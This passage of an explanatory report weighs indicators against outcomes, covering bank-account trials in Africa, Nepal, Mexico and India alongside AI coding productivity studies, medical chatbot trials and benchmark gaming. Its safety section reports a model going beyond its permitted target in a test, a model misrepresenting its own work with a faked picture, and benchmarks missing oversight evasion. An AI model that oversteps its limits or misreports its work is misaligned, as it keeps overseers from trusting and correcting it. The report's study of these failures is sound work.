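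More releases do not necessarily mean more use. The researchers found more new apps in three of the four app marketplaces they studied, but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them. Usage would also be a bad measure for some software the study does not cover, such as a hospital's internal scheduling system.

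*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their merged pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, the researchers estimated that AI had raised the number to about 1.5 times its earlier level. They found little sign that developers had simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

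The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But this share can understate the proportion of faulty changes while output is growing. Suppose the company makes 1,000 changes in a month, 20 of them are faulty, and developers undo those 20 three months later. If the company is then making 1,500 changes a month, the reverts make up 1.3 percent of that month's total instead of 2 percent.

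Human review did not keep pace with the extra output, because pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the count of pull requests does not reflect this increase.

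In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) make a much smaller estimate. Using the code of 160,097 developers, they find that AI raised output by an estimated 3.6 percent. This figure describes the effect of AI at its current level of use, which they put at 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. The other two studies describe developers who had adopted the tools, so the results do not directly contradict each other.

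### Achievements that match the scores

Rising scores have also preceded real achievements. In mathematics, models went from solving problems set for them to producing new results. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it presented two new results on the gaps between prime numbers, along with record scores on scientific tests. People who took rising mathematics scores as a sign that models would soon contribute to research were right.

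New results are good evidence that high scores don't come only from memorised answers, since those results couldn't have been in the training data. They are weaker evidence about a model's success rate, because a list of solved problems omits the ones the model failed to solve.

Mathematics may also be an especially favourable case, because a proof has to meet the same standard in a test as in a journal, whereas a maintainer wants more from code than the tests check. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found a similar division inside AI companies. Agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as finding security flaws or making a program faster, but they performed significantly worse on other work. Benchmarks consist largely of tasks that are easy to verify, so they probably predict performance best on that kind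 of work.

Epoch AI looked at the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor merged changes that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI, according to estimates by three AI models. These estimates are also a proxy, although they measure work that the project kept.

### Safety scores and failures in use

The natural criterion for a safety score is how often the model causes harm in use. A single incident is weak evidence that the score was wrong, because a model that rarely causes harm can get a perfect score and still cause incidents when it is used heavily. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A benchmark with 300 tasks would have a 99.7 percent chance of finding no harm, but a company that ran the agent on a million tasks should expect about ten incidents.

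A bad score is more informative than a good one. GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its permitted target in OpenAI's test, which was a reason to expect it to behave similarly in real work when given the same kind of difficult task without extra safeguards.

Incidents can also involve behaviour that no benchmark tested. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. If a model evaded oversight in use, nobody could have predicted it from the model's scores on those questions, though the scores would still be accurate for what they measured. The faked bathroom picture is a milder example. A benchmark of harmful requests could not have detected it, because the client's request was harmless and the model misrepresented its own work.

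Average scores can hide failures that affect some users more than others. In research Caban describes, agents consistently served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse than speakers of Standard American English.

Safety in use also depends on the product and the people around the model. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of legal research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because of how the tools were built. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries. That rate does not show how many errors reach clients. If lawyers catch nine in ten, errors remain in about 1.7 percent of queries, and if they catch half, errors remain in about 8.5 percent. Finding out how many they catch requires observing the lawyers at work, because neither a benchmark of the model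 nor a test of the product measures this.

Incident counts also depend on how closely a company watches its models and how much it discloses, so a careful company may report more incidents than a careless one with a more dangerous model. A fair test of safety scores would compare incidents per million uses across several models, all monitored equally well.

### Who uses which model, and for what

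Developers choose whether to use AI, which model to use and what to ask of it. At the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters, even before they had AI, were submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues. The researchers therefore compared each developer with their own past and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. If adopters go from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while the others go from 20 to 24, the estimated effect is 10 − 4 = 6 pull requests a month.

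This is correct only if adopters would also have gained 4 without AI. Someone who starts using AI because a busy project is about to begin would have gained more than that anyway. The estimates also depend on the statistical method. Those for the average effect of adoption range from about 14 to 42 percent, and the lower ones are not statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

Demirer and colleagues used developers from a year earlier as their comparison group because many developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately. But with this comparison, anything else that made activity grow faster in one year than in the other would look like an effect of AI.

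Neither method can easily show whether a model with a higher benchmark score is more useful at work. A study by He and colleagues tried to measure the effect of three new Claude models, but developers' use of AI was rising when each one came out. As a check, they repeated the analysis as if one of the models had come out in August 2025, a month before the first actual release, and found an apparent effect as large as those of the real releases. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, did come out that month, so they may have contributed to that effect. Demirer and colleagues find that the effects of AI tools follow the timing of major model launches, but the tools were also changing.

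Randomly assigning who gets AI would remove much of this doubt, but METR (2026) found that more developers now refuse to join such trials because they do not want to work without AI.

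## Randomised experiments: giving people accounts and giving people AI tools

In a randomised experiment, researchers choose at random who is offered an account or an AI tool. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the offer.

Randomised experiments can test an indicator in the same way as Cronbach and Meehl's coaching example. Researchers raise the indicator, such as the share of people with accounts, and check whether people also become better off.

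### Free accounts in Uganda, Malawi and Chile

Dupas and colleagues ran almost the same trial in three countries. They recruited 2,160 households in Uganda and 2,107 in Malawi, and 1,975 people in Chile, none of whom had an account at a bank or similar institution, and offered about half of them a basic savings account. In Uganda, opening an account normally cost about $15, or half of what a respondent spent in a month. The researchers covered the fees for two years in Uganda and Malawi, and helped people get the passport photos and identity letters that the institutions required. The Chilean account was already free, so they only helped with the paperwork.

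| Share of people offered an account who … | Uganda | Malawi | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|
| opened it | 54% | 69% | 17% |
| made at least one deposit | 42% | 41% | 6% |
| made at least two deposits | 32% | 25% | 5% |
| made at least five deposits within two years | 17% | 10% | 3% |

Malawi ranks first by accounts opened but second by regular use. Among Malawians who opened an account, about 59 percent (41 out of 69) ever put money in, and about 14 percent made five deposits. The Findex would count everyone who opened an account as an account owner.

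Those who did use their accounts used them a good deal. People who made at least five deposits put in an average of $529 in Uganda, $648 in Malawi and $1,858 in Chile over the study period. They usually withdrew the money at about the same rate, so their balances stayed low.

In Uganda and Malawi, the researchers then surveyed both groups three times over about a year and a half. Savings at formal institutions were $8.80 higher in Uganda and $3.90 higher in Malawi among people offered an account. But people had moved some of this money from other savings. In Malawi, cash kept at home fell by about $2, about half of the gain at the bank, so bank records alone would have overstated the effect on total saving.

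Total savings rose by about $5 in Uganda and $1.40 in Malawi, or roughly 10 percent of what the comparison group had. The Malawian increase could easily be due to chance. The Ugandan increase is statistically significant only if the researchers limit the influence of the largest values and adjust for differences in the two groups' initial savings. They found no clear effect on income, business, spending, health or education. They did not run these surveys in Chile, because only 3 percent of people there used the accounts regularly and the surveys would have had almost no chance of detecting an effect.

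Most Ugandans and Malawians who didn't use their accounts said they were too poor to save, and people who lived further from a branch used them less. The accounts also paid interest far below inflation, which was 10.7 percent a year in Uganda and 14 percent in Malawi.

In Chile, going without an account seems to have been mostly a choice. About 73 percent of the households there received government assistance, nearly always without a bank account, and 86 percent of respondents expected public programmes to pay for most or all of a major operation. Nearly half had bought something in instalments in the past year. These people could have had a free account but saw little use for one, so their lack of an account is a poor measure of their access.

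### How low use dilutes the average

Dupas and colleagues compared everyone who was offered an account with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect. If the offer does nothing for people who don't use the account,

effect of the offer = share who use the account × average effect on users

If 10 percent of people use the account and their savings grow by 30 percent, the average for the whole group rises by only 0.10 × 30 = 3 percent. A survey could easily miss a 3 percent change, even though a 30 percent increase would matter a great deal to the people who used the account.

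In Malawi, the offer raised monthly spending by an estimated $0.42, with a standard error of $0.84, so the 95 percent range runs from a fall of about $1.20 to a rise of about $2.10. If the whole effect came from the 10 percent who made at least five deposits, the range for these users is ten times as wide, from a fall of $12 to a rise of $21. Average monthly spending in the comparison group was $21, so the data are compatible with regular users doubling their spending, not changing it, or cutting it by more than half.

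In Uganda, where 17 percent were regular users, the same calculation gives a range from a fall of $12 to a rise of $15, compared with average spending of $33. Dupas and colleagues accordingly report no discernible average effects in the abstract of the published version, but say they cannot rule out large effects for active users.

Simply comparing regular users with people who were never offered an account would lose the benefit of randomisation. Malawians who went on to use their accounts regularly had savings of $34 before the trial, compared with $12 for everyone offered an account, so they would have looked better off even if the account had done nothing for them. The researchers also could not pick out similar people in the comparison group, because everything they had measured, including wealth, education and distance, explained at most 11 percent of the variation in use.

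A larger trial would help, but it would have to be very large. If 10 percent of people use the account instead of 80 percent, the same effect on users produces an average effect one-eighth as big. The number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the average effect, so the trial needs 8² = 64 times as many.

The diluted average is still the right number for a government deciding whether to pay for free accounts for everyone, since it would pay for the unused accounts too. Dupas and colleagues conclude that expanding access to basic accounts is unlikely to improve welfare noticeably on average. Someone deciding whether to open an account would want to know the effect on users, which this trial could not measure precisely.

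### Accounts that people used more

J-PAL's *Reducing the costs of saving* (2020), a review by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, covers 14 evaluations of cheaper or more convenient accounts. Six of them, counting each country of the trial above separately, compare as follows:

| Place and people | Opened an account | Used it regularly | Other effects found |
|---|---|---|---|
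| Kenya, small entrepreneurs | 87% | 41% (2 transactions in 6 months) | More business investment and spending |
| Nepal, women in slums | 84% | 80% (2 deposits in a year) | More spending on education; better able to cope with shocks |
| Malawi, rural households | 69% | 10% (5 deposits in 2 years) | None |
| Kenya, rural households | 69% | 15% (5 transactions in 2½ years) | Less borrowing from family, more help to neighbours |
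| Uganda, rural households | 54% | 17% (5 deposits in 2 years) | None |
| Chile, low-income region | 17% | 3% (5 deposits in 2 years) | Not measured |

The Kenyan entrepreneurs and the Nepalese women opened accounts at nearly the same rate, but the Nepalese women were about twice as likely to use them. Different definitions of regular use explain some of the variation in the table, but not most of it. The test in Uganda and Malawi was looser than Nepal's, requiring only two deposits in two years, yet only 32 percent of Ugandans and 25 percent of Malawians met it.

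Of the ten studies in J-PAL's review that looked beyond savings, seven found generally positive effects. This is more encouraging than the results from Uganda and Malawi, but the count probably overstates the benefits of accounts a little. A study that tests 13 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent level has about an even chance (1 − 0.95¹³ = 49 percent) of finding at least one "effect" by luck, and the effects in the table are of several different kinds.

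The Nepalese trial had the highest use. Prina (2015), in *Banking the poor via savings accounts*, used a public lottery to decide which women running households in 19 slums around the city of Pokhara were offered accounts. The accounts had no fees, and a small local office in each slum was open for three hours twice a week. Prina reports in an earlier draft that women offered an account made 0.8 deposits a week, or about 40 a year. Even the regular users in Uganda made only 13 deposits in two years.

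Distance and income probably explain much of the difference. The Nepalese women could bank where they lived, while the average Malawian in the trial lived about 6 kilometres from the branch. The Nepalese households earned about $24 a week, whereas Malawian respondents and their spouses together reported about $34 a month.

High use made the benefits easier to detect, but their size remains uncertain. Prina's published estimates for income, total spending and assets are too imprecise to support a conclusion, although the draft had reported a 16 percent rise in total assets. There is clearer evidence that households shifted their spending towards education, meat and fish, coped better with shocks, and said their finances had improved. The reported improvement in finances calls for some caution, because the women knew whether they had won the lottery, and the bank belonged to a local charity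 that also ran their kindergartens.

### Debit cards for people who already had accounts

Mexico's government changed how people could use their accounts without changing how many people had one. It had been paying cash benefits into savings accounts without debit cards at Bansefi, a state bank. About 90 percent of recipients made one withdrawal every two months and took out nearly the whole payment. From 2009, the government introduced debit cards area by area.

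Bachas, Gertler and colleagues (2021), in *How Debit Cards Enable the Poor to Save More*, used the staggered introduction of the cards as a natural experiment, comparing people who already had cards with people who would get them later. After two years with a card, recipients had built up savings equal to 2 percent of their annual income. In the working paper, which draws on nearly 350,000 accounts, Bachas and colleagues report that the share of recipients with significant savings in the account rose from 13 to 87 percent over those two years. The ownership rate would not have captured this change, since everyone in the study had an account from the start.

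Bansefi had about 500 branches, but the cards gave people access to more than 27,000 cash machines across Mexico, cutting the typical distance to their money from 4.8 to 1.3 kilometres. Withdrawals per month immediately rose by 40 percent, but most people did not start saving right away. They left small sums in the account and checked the balance often, then checked less as they saved more. People who had held a card for longer were also more likely to say they trusted the bank. Bachas and colleagues infer that much of the delay in saving was because people needed time to satisfy themselves that their money was safe.

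The cards were not assigned by lottery, so the result depends on the assumption that areas with early and late cards would otherwise have followed the same path. The extra saving also came out of current spending. After a year with the card, households had cut their spending by the equivalent of 4.9 percent of their income, though the margin of error is wide. Whether they were better off depends on what the savings later helped them avoid, such as an expensive loan.

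### Mobile money in Kenya and Mozambique

Suri and Jack, in *The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money* (2016), make the boldest claim for any financial service in this literature. They estimate that M-PESA, Kenya's main mobile money service, lifted 194,000 households, or 2 percent of Kenyan households, out of extreme poverty.

Suri and Jack studied the spread of M-PESA's agents (the shopkeepers and others who take deposits and pay out cash), because nobody had assigned M-PESA at random. They counted how many agents each household gained within a kilometre between 2008 and 2010, and compared living standards in 2014. Female-headed households that gained six agents consumed about 18.5 percent more per person than those that gained none, and their rate of extreme poverty was 9 percentage points lower. Women also moved out of farming and into business.

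The comparison is fair only if agents did not favour places that were about to prosper anyway. Using earlier data, Suri and Jack found that places that later gained many agents had not been richer or better protected against shocks before M-PESA arrived. The survey had also lost 35 percent of its households outside Nairobi by 2014, which weakens the evidence, though the main results held in villages that lost fewer households.

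The average result is less secure than the result for women. When Suri and Jack measured how much each household's consumption had grown since 2008, instead of its level in 2014, the overall effect was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Only households headed by women still showed a gain.

Data on account ownership could not have revealed any of these differences. By 2014, someone in 96 percent of Kenyan households used M-PESA. Households that had gained more agents nearby were no more likely to use it than others, and differed only in having had easier access to it, and for longer.

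In a 2019 critique, *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?*, Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere object that Suri and Jack left out business failures, the harm that new traders do to existing ones, and debt. They cite a Kenyan survey in which almost 46 percent of small businesses closed within a year. The objection about failures is the weakest of the three, because Suri and Jack measured what households were consuming in 2014, and a household whose business had failed by then would have counted as poor.

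Displacement is a more serious problem. If women near the agents gained 5 percent by taking customers from traders further away, who lost 5 percent, the comparison would show a gain of about 10 percent when there was none overall. Debt could also exaggerate the gain, because a household that borrows to buy food looks better off until it has to repay. Bateman and colleagues give reasons to expect both problems, but they do not measure how much of the estimated gain either one explains.

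A randomised trial in Mozambique avoids the problem of agents choosing where to set up. *Is mobile money changing rural Africa?* (2025) studies the introduction of mobile money in villages that had never had it. More people moved away, and those who stayed received more money from relatives and were better off, particularly after floods or a misfortune in the family. Farming activity and investment fell, so a researcher who measured only farm investment would have concluded that mobile money did harm.

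These services let people receive money from others, whereas the accounts in Uganda and Malawi were little more than a safe place to keep it. People who are too poor to save may still have a relative in the city who can send them money after a flood. The account ownership indicator counts both kinds of service without distinguishing between them.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

A service helps someone only if it is available, the person takes it up and uses it well, and using it improves the outcome. In the account trials, most of the potential benefit was lost because people opened accounts but didn't go on to use them. In trials of AI tools, participants have usually agreed to use the tool, so the results depend more on how well they use it.

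Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a trial of chatbots as medical advisers, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). In the trial, 1,298 people in the United Kingdom read descriptions of medical situations and were asked to say what might be wrong and what to do, such as see a doctor or call an ambulance. They were randomly assigned to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever source they would normally use, such as a search engine.

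When given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People who worked with the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the comparison group. The models alone were right about what to do next 56.3 percent of the time, and people using them were right less than 44.2 percent of the time.

The success rate at naming conditions was almost two-thirds lower when a person used the model than when the model worked alone. Some users left out symptoms that the model needed. In other conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition among several suggestions, but the user did not pick it out. A medical exam avoids both problems because its questions contain all the relevant facts and the examiner marks the model's answer instead of the patient's decision.

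However, the participants were acting out a written case. People with real symptoms know more about them than a paragraph can describe, and have more reason to keep asking questions. The trial is strong evidence that a model's score on medical questions does not carry over to its users, but weaker evidence of how often real patients make mistakes.

Since then, researchers have tested whether a chatbot does better when it leads the conversation. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. Participants prepared for a doctor's appointment with either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two that took them through set steps. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive, better suited to the patient and about as safe. Participants who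 used the structured chatbots more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

These are still proxies for a better appointment, because participants answered the survey straight after the conversation, before they had seen the doctor. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial also cannot show whether using one is better than making a list on paper.

In *SymptomAI* (2026), a larger trial, researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people to one of five ways of discussing their symptoms with a language model. They expected that a model told to ask follow-up questions would include the right diagnosis in its top five more often than one that let the user lead. Clinicians judge the model's list of possible diagnoses against lists by other clinicians. This design tests whether the model gets the facts it needs from the user, but not whether the user then draws the right conclusion, which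 was the other weak point in the 2025 trial.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR tested whether AI made skilled programmers faster on their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects had over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed for each one.

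The measure was

change = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI not allowed) − 1

so −50 percent would mean that AI halved the time. Beforehand, the developers expected −24 percent. The result was +19 percent, with a 95 percent range from +2 to +39. Yet after the trial, the developers still thought AI had saved them 20 percent. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, they took about 119 and believed they had taken about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent.

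Like Dupas and colleagues, METR measured the effect of an offer, since developers could choose not to use AI on a task where it was allowed. Low use can shrink the measured effect towards zero, but it cannot turn a speedup into a slowdown, so it does not explain METR's result.

Earlier trials had found that AI sped up coding by 21 to 56 percent. Becker and colleagues point out that the tasks in those trials were artificial. In the trial with the largest effect, programmers wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. This task resembles a benchmark problem, and the models had probably been trained on many like it. Trials in real workplaces had also found gains, but measured them in lines of code or pull requests, which can increase without more work getting done. METR fixed the list of tasks before randomly assigning them, so splitting the work into smaller pieces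 could not affect the result.

The slowdown would have been hard to predict from the models' benchmark scores at the time. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In METR's later study of pull requests, code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed automated tests much more often than it satisfied maintainers. The tasks in the trial took two hours on average, and the projects had strict standards, so the developers may have had a lot to correct.

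Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Fewer than half of the developers had used the main AI tool, a code editor called Cursor, before the trial. The researchers state that the result does not apply to other settings or future models.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR now estimated that AI cut the original developers' time by 18 percent (with a range from a 38 percent cut to a 9 percent increase) and the new developers' time by 4 percent (from a 15 percent cut to a 9 percent increase). Neither result is statistically significant, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger.

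The reason is that developers kept tasks out of the randomisation when they expected AI to help most. Between 30 and 50 percent of them said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand, and that AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI saves 25 of the 100 hours, or 25 percent. If the developer holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial includes only seven tasks, and AI saves 10 of their 70 hours, or 14 percent.

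Some of this also happened in the first trial. A participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* about not submitting tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19 percent slowdown therefore applies to tasks that developers were willing to do with or without AI, and AI's effect across all their work may have been better.

The second trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could not say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that the trial did not reliably measure the effect of AI at the time.

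No other design solves every problem. If METR assigned each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, developers could not hold back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join. METR could set the tasks itself so that developers could not choose them, but the tasks would be less like real work. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade people to give up AI for a while.

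Surveys are cheaper than randomised trials, and in May 2026 METR (2026) published one asking people how much AI speeds up their work and adds to its value. METR considers surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people find it hard to answer complicated questions about quantities. Its own first trial is a good reason for caution, since developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and their estimate was off by about 39 percentage points.

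### What follows for the two indicators

Like Kenya's survey, the account trials are evidence against treating account ownership as a sign that people are better off, at least for basic savings accounts among poor rural households. They don't undermine its use as a measure of access, because the Malawians who opened accounts did gain access to a bank.

The trials also provide little evidence about people who already have accounts, because those who open one unprompted are likely to have more use for it than people who needed a free offer. And a trial that gives accounts to a thousand households cannot show what happens when everyone in a country has one, and employers change how they pay and shops change how they charge.

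The AI trials test their indicator less directly. Dupas and colleagues raised account ownership itself, whereas METR gave some developers access to models whose benchmark scores stayed the same. The slowdown is evidence against assuming that a high coding score means faster work, but it does not show whether a higher-scoring model would have helped more. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to models with different scores and check whether those given higher-scoring models did better. The 2025 medical trial came close to this design, with three models, and none of them gave its users an advantage over the comparison group.

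AI results also go out of date quickly. The models in METR's first trial and in the medical trial are about two years old and far behind current ones. A newer model may write code that needs less correction, or prompt a patient for a detail that an older one missed, so neither the 19 percent slowdown nor the 34.5 percent success rate describes the tools people use today. But users may not have improved as fast as the models, and only a new trial could show how much of the gap remains.

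Account trials age too, if more slowly. When Dupas and colleagues began their work in Malawi, mobile money had not yet arrived there.

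## Cases where the indicator became a target

An indicator that tracks its construct well can stop doing so once someone's promotion, sales or permission to operate depends on the number. Governments set targets for account ownership and AI companies compete on benchmark scores, so both indicators are open to this problem.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, central banks noticed that total spending moved with the amount of money in the economy, and hoped to steer spending by controlling that amount. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, warned in 1975 that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's law in the later wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's version is stronger, because Goodhart described a tendency,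 which leaves open how much of the relationship survives.

A small model shows what can happen. Suppose that

score = C + g

where C is the construct and g is anything that raises the score without raising C. If g is unrelated to C, the correlation between the score and C is √(variance of C / (variance of C + variance of g)). With variances of 1 and 0.25, the correlation is 0.89. If a target leads some people to game the score much more than others, and the variance of g rises to 4, the correlation falls to 0.45. But if everyone gains the same ten points from gaming, the score still ranks people correctly, and the only fault is that every score is ten points too high.

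People can game an indicator without cheating, by shifting their effort to what it measures. A bank clerk who needs half an hour to open an account and another half hour to show the customer how to use it can do 40 of each in a 40-hour week. If the bank rewards only openings, the clerk can open 80 accounts and teach nobody. The count of accounts is still correct, but having an account is now weaker evidence that the customer uses it.

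Manipulation makes the count itself wrong or meaningless. The measured party may also behave differently during the measurement. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions during it. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not show what the same car emitted on the road.

These problems need different remedies. Rewarding account use as well as account openings would help with the clerk, and an audit can catch manipulation, but catching Volkswagen required measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

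### Jan Dhan accounts in India

India's government launched the Jan Dhan programme in August 2014 to give every household a bank account, and set the banks a first target of 75 million new accounts by late January 2015. The banks opened more than 100 million. By April 2022, according to the World Bank report that Rediff quotes, the programme had brought 450 million Indians into the formal banking system.

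That figure is probably a count of accounts, because it is too high to be the number of new account owners. Account ownership rose from 53 percent of adults in 2014 to 78 percent in 2021. India had roughly 930 million adults at the start of that period and 1.05 billion at the end, so the number of owners grew by about 330 million, from 490 million to 820 million. Many of the other 120 million accounts presumably went to people who already had one, since a target for accounts gives a bank as much credit for a second account as for a first.

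Most of the early Jan Dhan accounts were empty, which embarrassed the government, and reducing the share of zero-balance accounts became a second target for banks. In September 2016, The Indian Express reported that bank staff had been depositing one rupee in empty accounts to lower that share. Using records obtained under India's freedom of information law, the newspaper counted about 10.5 million accounts that held exactly one rupee.

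This is a clear case of manipulation, but it explains only a little of the improvement. The share of zero-balance accounts had fallen from about 76 percent in September 2014 to about 24 percent in August 2016, when there were some 240 million accounts. The one-rupee accounts made up 10.5 / 240 = 4.4 percent of them. Even if bank staff had made every one of those deposits, the share without them would have been about 28 percent. (The true effect may be larger, because staff could also have deposited two rupees, or ten.)

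The balance was a poor measure of use even before it became a target. Someone who withdraws all of a monthly benefit, as the Mexican recipients did before they got debit cards, has an empty account most of the time, while an untouched account with one rupee in it counts as used.

Transactions are better evidence, and harder to fake for long. *Banking the Unbanked: What Do 255 Million New Bank Accounts Reveal about Financial Access?* (Agarwal, Alok and colleagues, 2017) examined bank records of the programme's new accounts and found that people used them more over time. This supports CGAP's suspicion that new owners need time. But some of the later growth may not have been voluntary, because the government paid more and more benefits into the accounts, and in November 2016 it abolished the two highest-value banknotes, so people had to take their cash to a bank.

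The 2021 Findex survey asked Indians with inactive accounts why they didn't use them. According to Rediff, nearly half mentioned distance, a lack of trust or having no need for an account, nearly 40 percent said they had too little money, and about 30 percent were not comfortable using an account by themselves. A drive to open accounts by a certain date does little to address these reasons. Nobody had set a target for helping people use their accounts, which takes longer than opening them.

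India's finance ministry told parliament in August 2025 that 130 million of the 560 million Jan Dhan accounts, or 23 percent, were inoperative, meaning the customer had made no transaction for more than two years. The share was about 20 percent at the end of 2023. This increase is compatible with the fall in the Findex's inactivity rate for India, because a person who uses one account can have another that is idle.

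The new accounts existed and their owners reported them to Gallup, so the target didn't make the ownership rate false. For several years, though, it weakened the link between owning an account and using one. The link then recovered, which Strathern's version of Goodhart's law does not predict.

### Universal Financial Access by 2020

In 2015, the World Bank and a group of partners adopted the goal of Universal Financial Access by 2020, under which every adult in the world would have access to an account for storing money and for sending and receiving payments. The Bank committed to helping a billion people gain that access. In its own 2021 survey, 76 percent of adults owned an account, well short of the universal goal.

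Because the figure measures ownership rather than access, which was the goal, the Chileans who saw little use for a free account counted as a shortfall. Anyone who targets 100 percent ownership has to persuade such people to open accounts or, more quickly, open accounts for them.

The Findex is harder to manipulate than the zero-balance count. Its answers come from people in their homes, not from the banks that opened the accounts, so a clerk cannot change them with a one-rupee deposit. The World Bank did have an interest in a good result, because it had set the goal and ran the survey. But it published the inactivity figures that Rhyne and Kelly used against its 2017 headline, and its 2021 figure showed that it had missed the goal. The survey's main weakness was that it correctly counted accounts even if they had been opened only to meet the goal.

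### Test questions in the training data

An AI developer has more ways to raise a score than a government has to raise account ownership. The simplest is to train the model on the test, which AI researchers call data contamination. This can happen by accident because developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, where people post benchmark questions and answers.

If a model has memorised a share k of the questions, and would otherwise answer a share p correctly,

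score = k + (1 − k)p

If a model can solve 60 percent of a certain type of problem and has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test, it scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70 percent. It would score only 60 percent on new questions of the same type, so researchers usually look for contamination by testing models on new questions. For example, models have scored lower on new problems like those in GSM8K than on GSM8K itself.

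A model's benchmark score can be inflated even if the model hasn't memorised the exact questions. Branford and Kraft quote a suspicion that developers aiming for high scores on SWE-bench, the coding benchmark, choose training examples that closely resemble its tasks, which would have much the same effect. They give no measurement of this. The practice is hard to condemn outright, because people also learn to program by solving similar problems, but it makes the score misleading if the gain doesn't carry over to other code. If the gain carries over only in part, one would expect a gap like the one METR found between passing the tests and satisfying maintainers, though that gap has other possible explanations.

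Outsiders can rarely check what a developer trained on, so relying on a score also means trusting the developer. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 with a record result on FrontierMath. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation, and that OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built it, kept this secret until the announcement. They also report that only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training on the problems. None of this shows that OpenAI did so, but readers of the announcement had no way to tell. The mathematics that OpenAI's models have produced since then also makes it unlikely that their ability was an illusion.

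### Choosing which results to show

A developer can also improve its reported scores by selecting results, without changing the model. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for Llama 4, released in 2025, "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Suppose one version scores 80 in conversation and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 80. A table showing the better score in each category would correctly report two scores of 80, but neither version achieves both.

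*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the voting site LMArena before it released Llama 4. A developer who tests many versions and publishes the best result benefits from luck. If all 27 were equally good and their ratings varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. By the Elo formula, those 20 points raise the share of comparisons won from 50 to 53 percent, a small difference that can be enough to change the order at the top of a leaderboard.

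If the versions really differ, picking the best is ordinary product development, as long as the company releases the version it picked and tests it again. The second test matters because any luck that raised that version's first score won't carry over.

### Training to a safety test

An Anthropic experiment reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) tested something close to Cronbach and Meehl's example of coaching. The researchers trained older Claude models in several ways, then measured their scores on a particular safety test and audited their behaviour separately. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the audit results.

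Broader training did better. Teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour to about zero in a test where it faced fictional dilemmas itself, even though the two tasks are very different. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped.

A rise in a safety score can therefore come from a general improvement or from one that hardly extends beyond the test, and the score alone cannot show which. Readers who know that the developer trained on similar cases should give the score less weight. A separate audit helps as long as the developer doesn't use it to guide training. If a developer tries 20 training methods and keeps the one with the best audit result, the audit has also become a target, and some of that method's lead will be luck, as with the 27 versions of Llama.

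### Models that recognise tests

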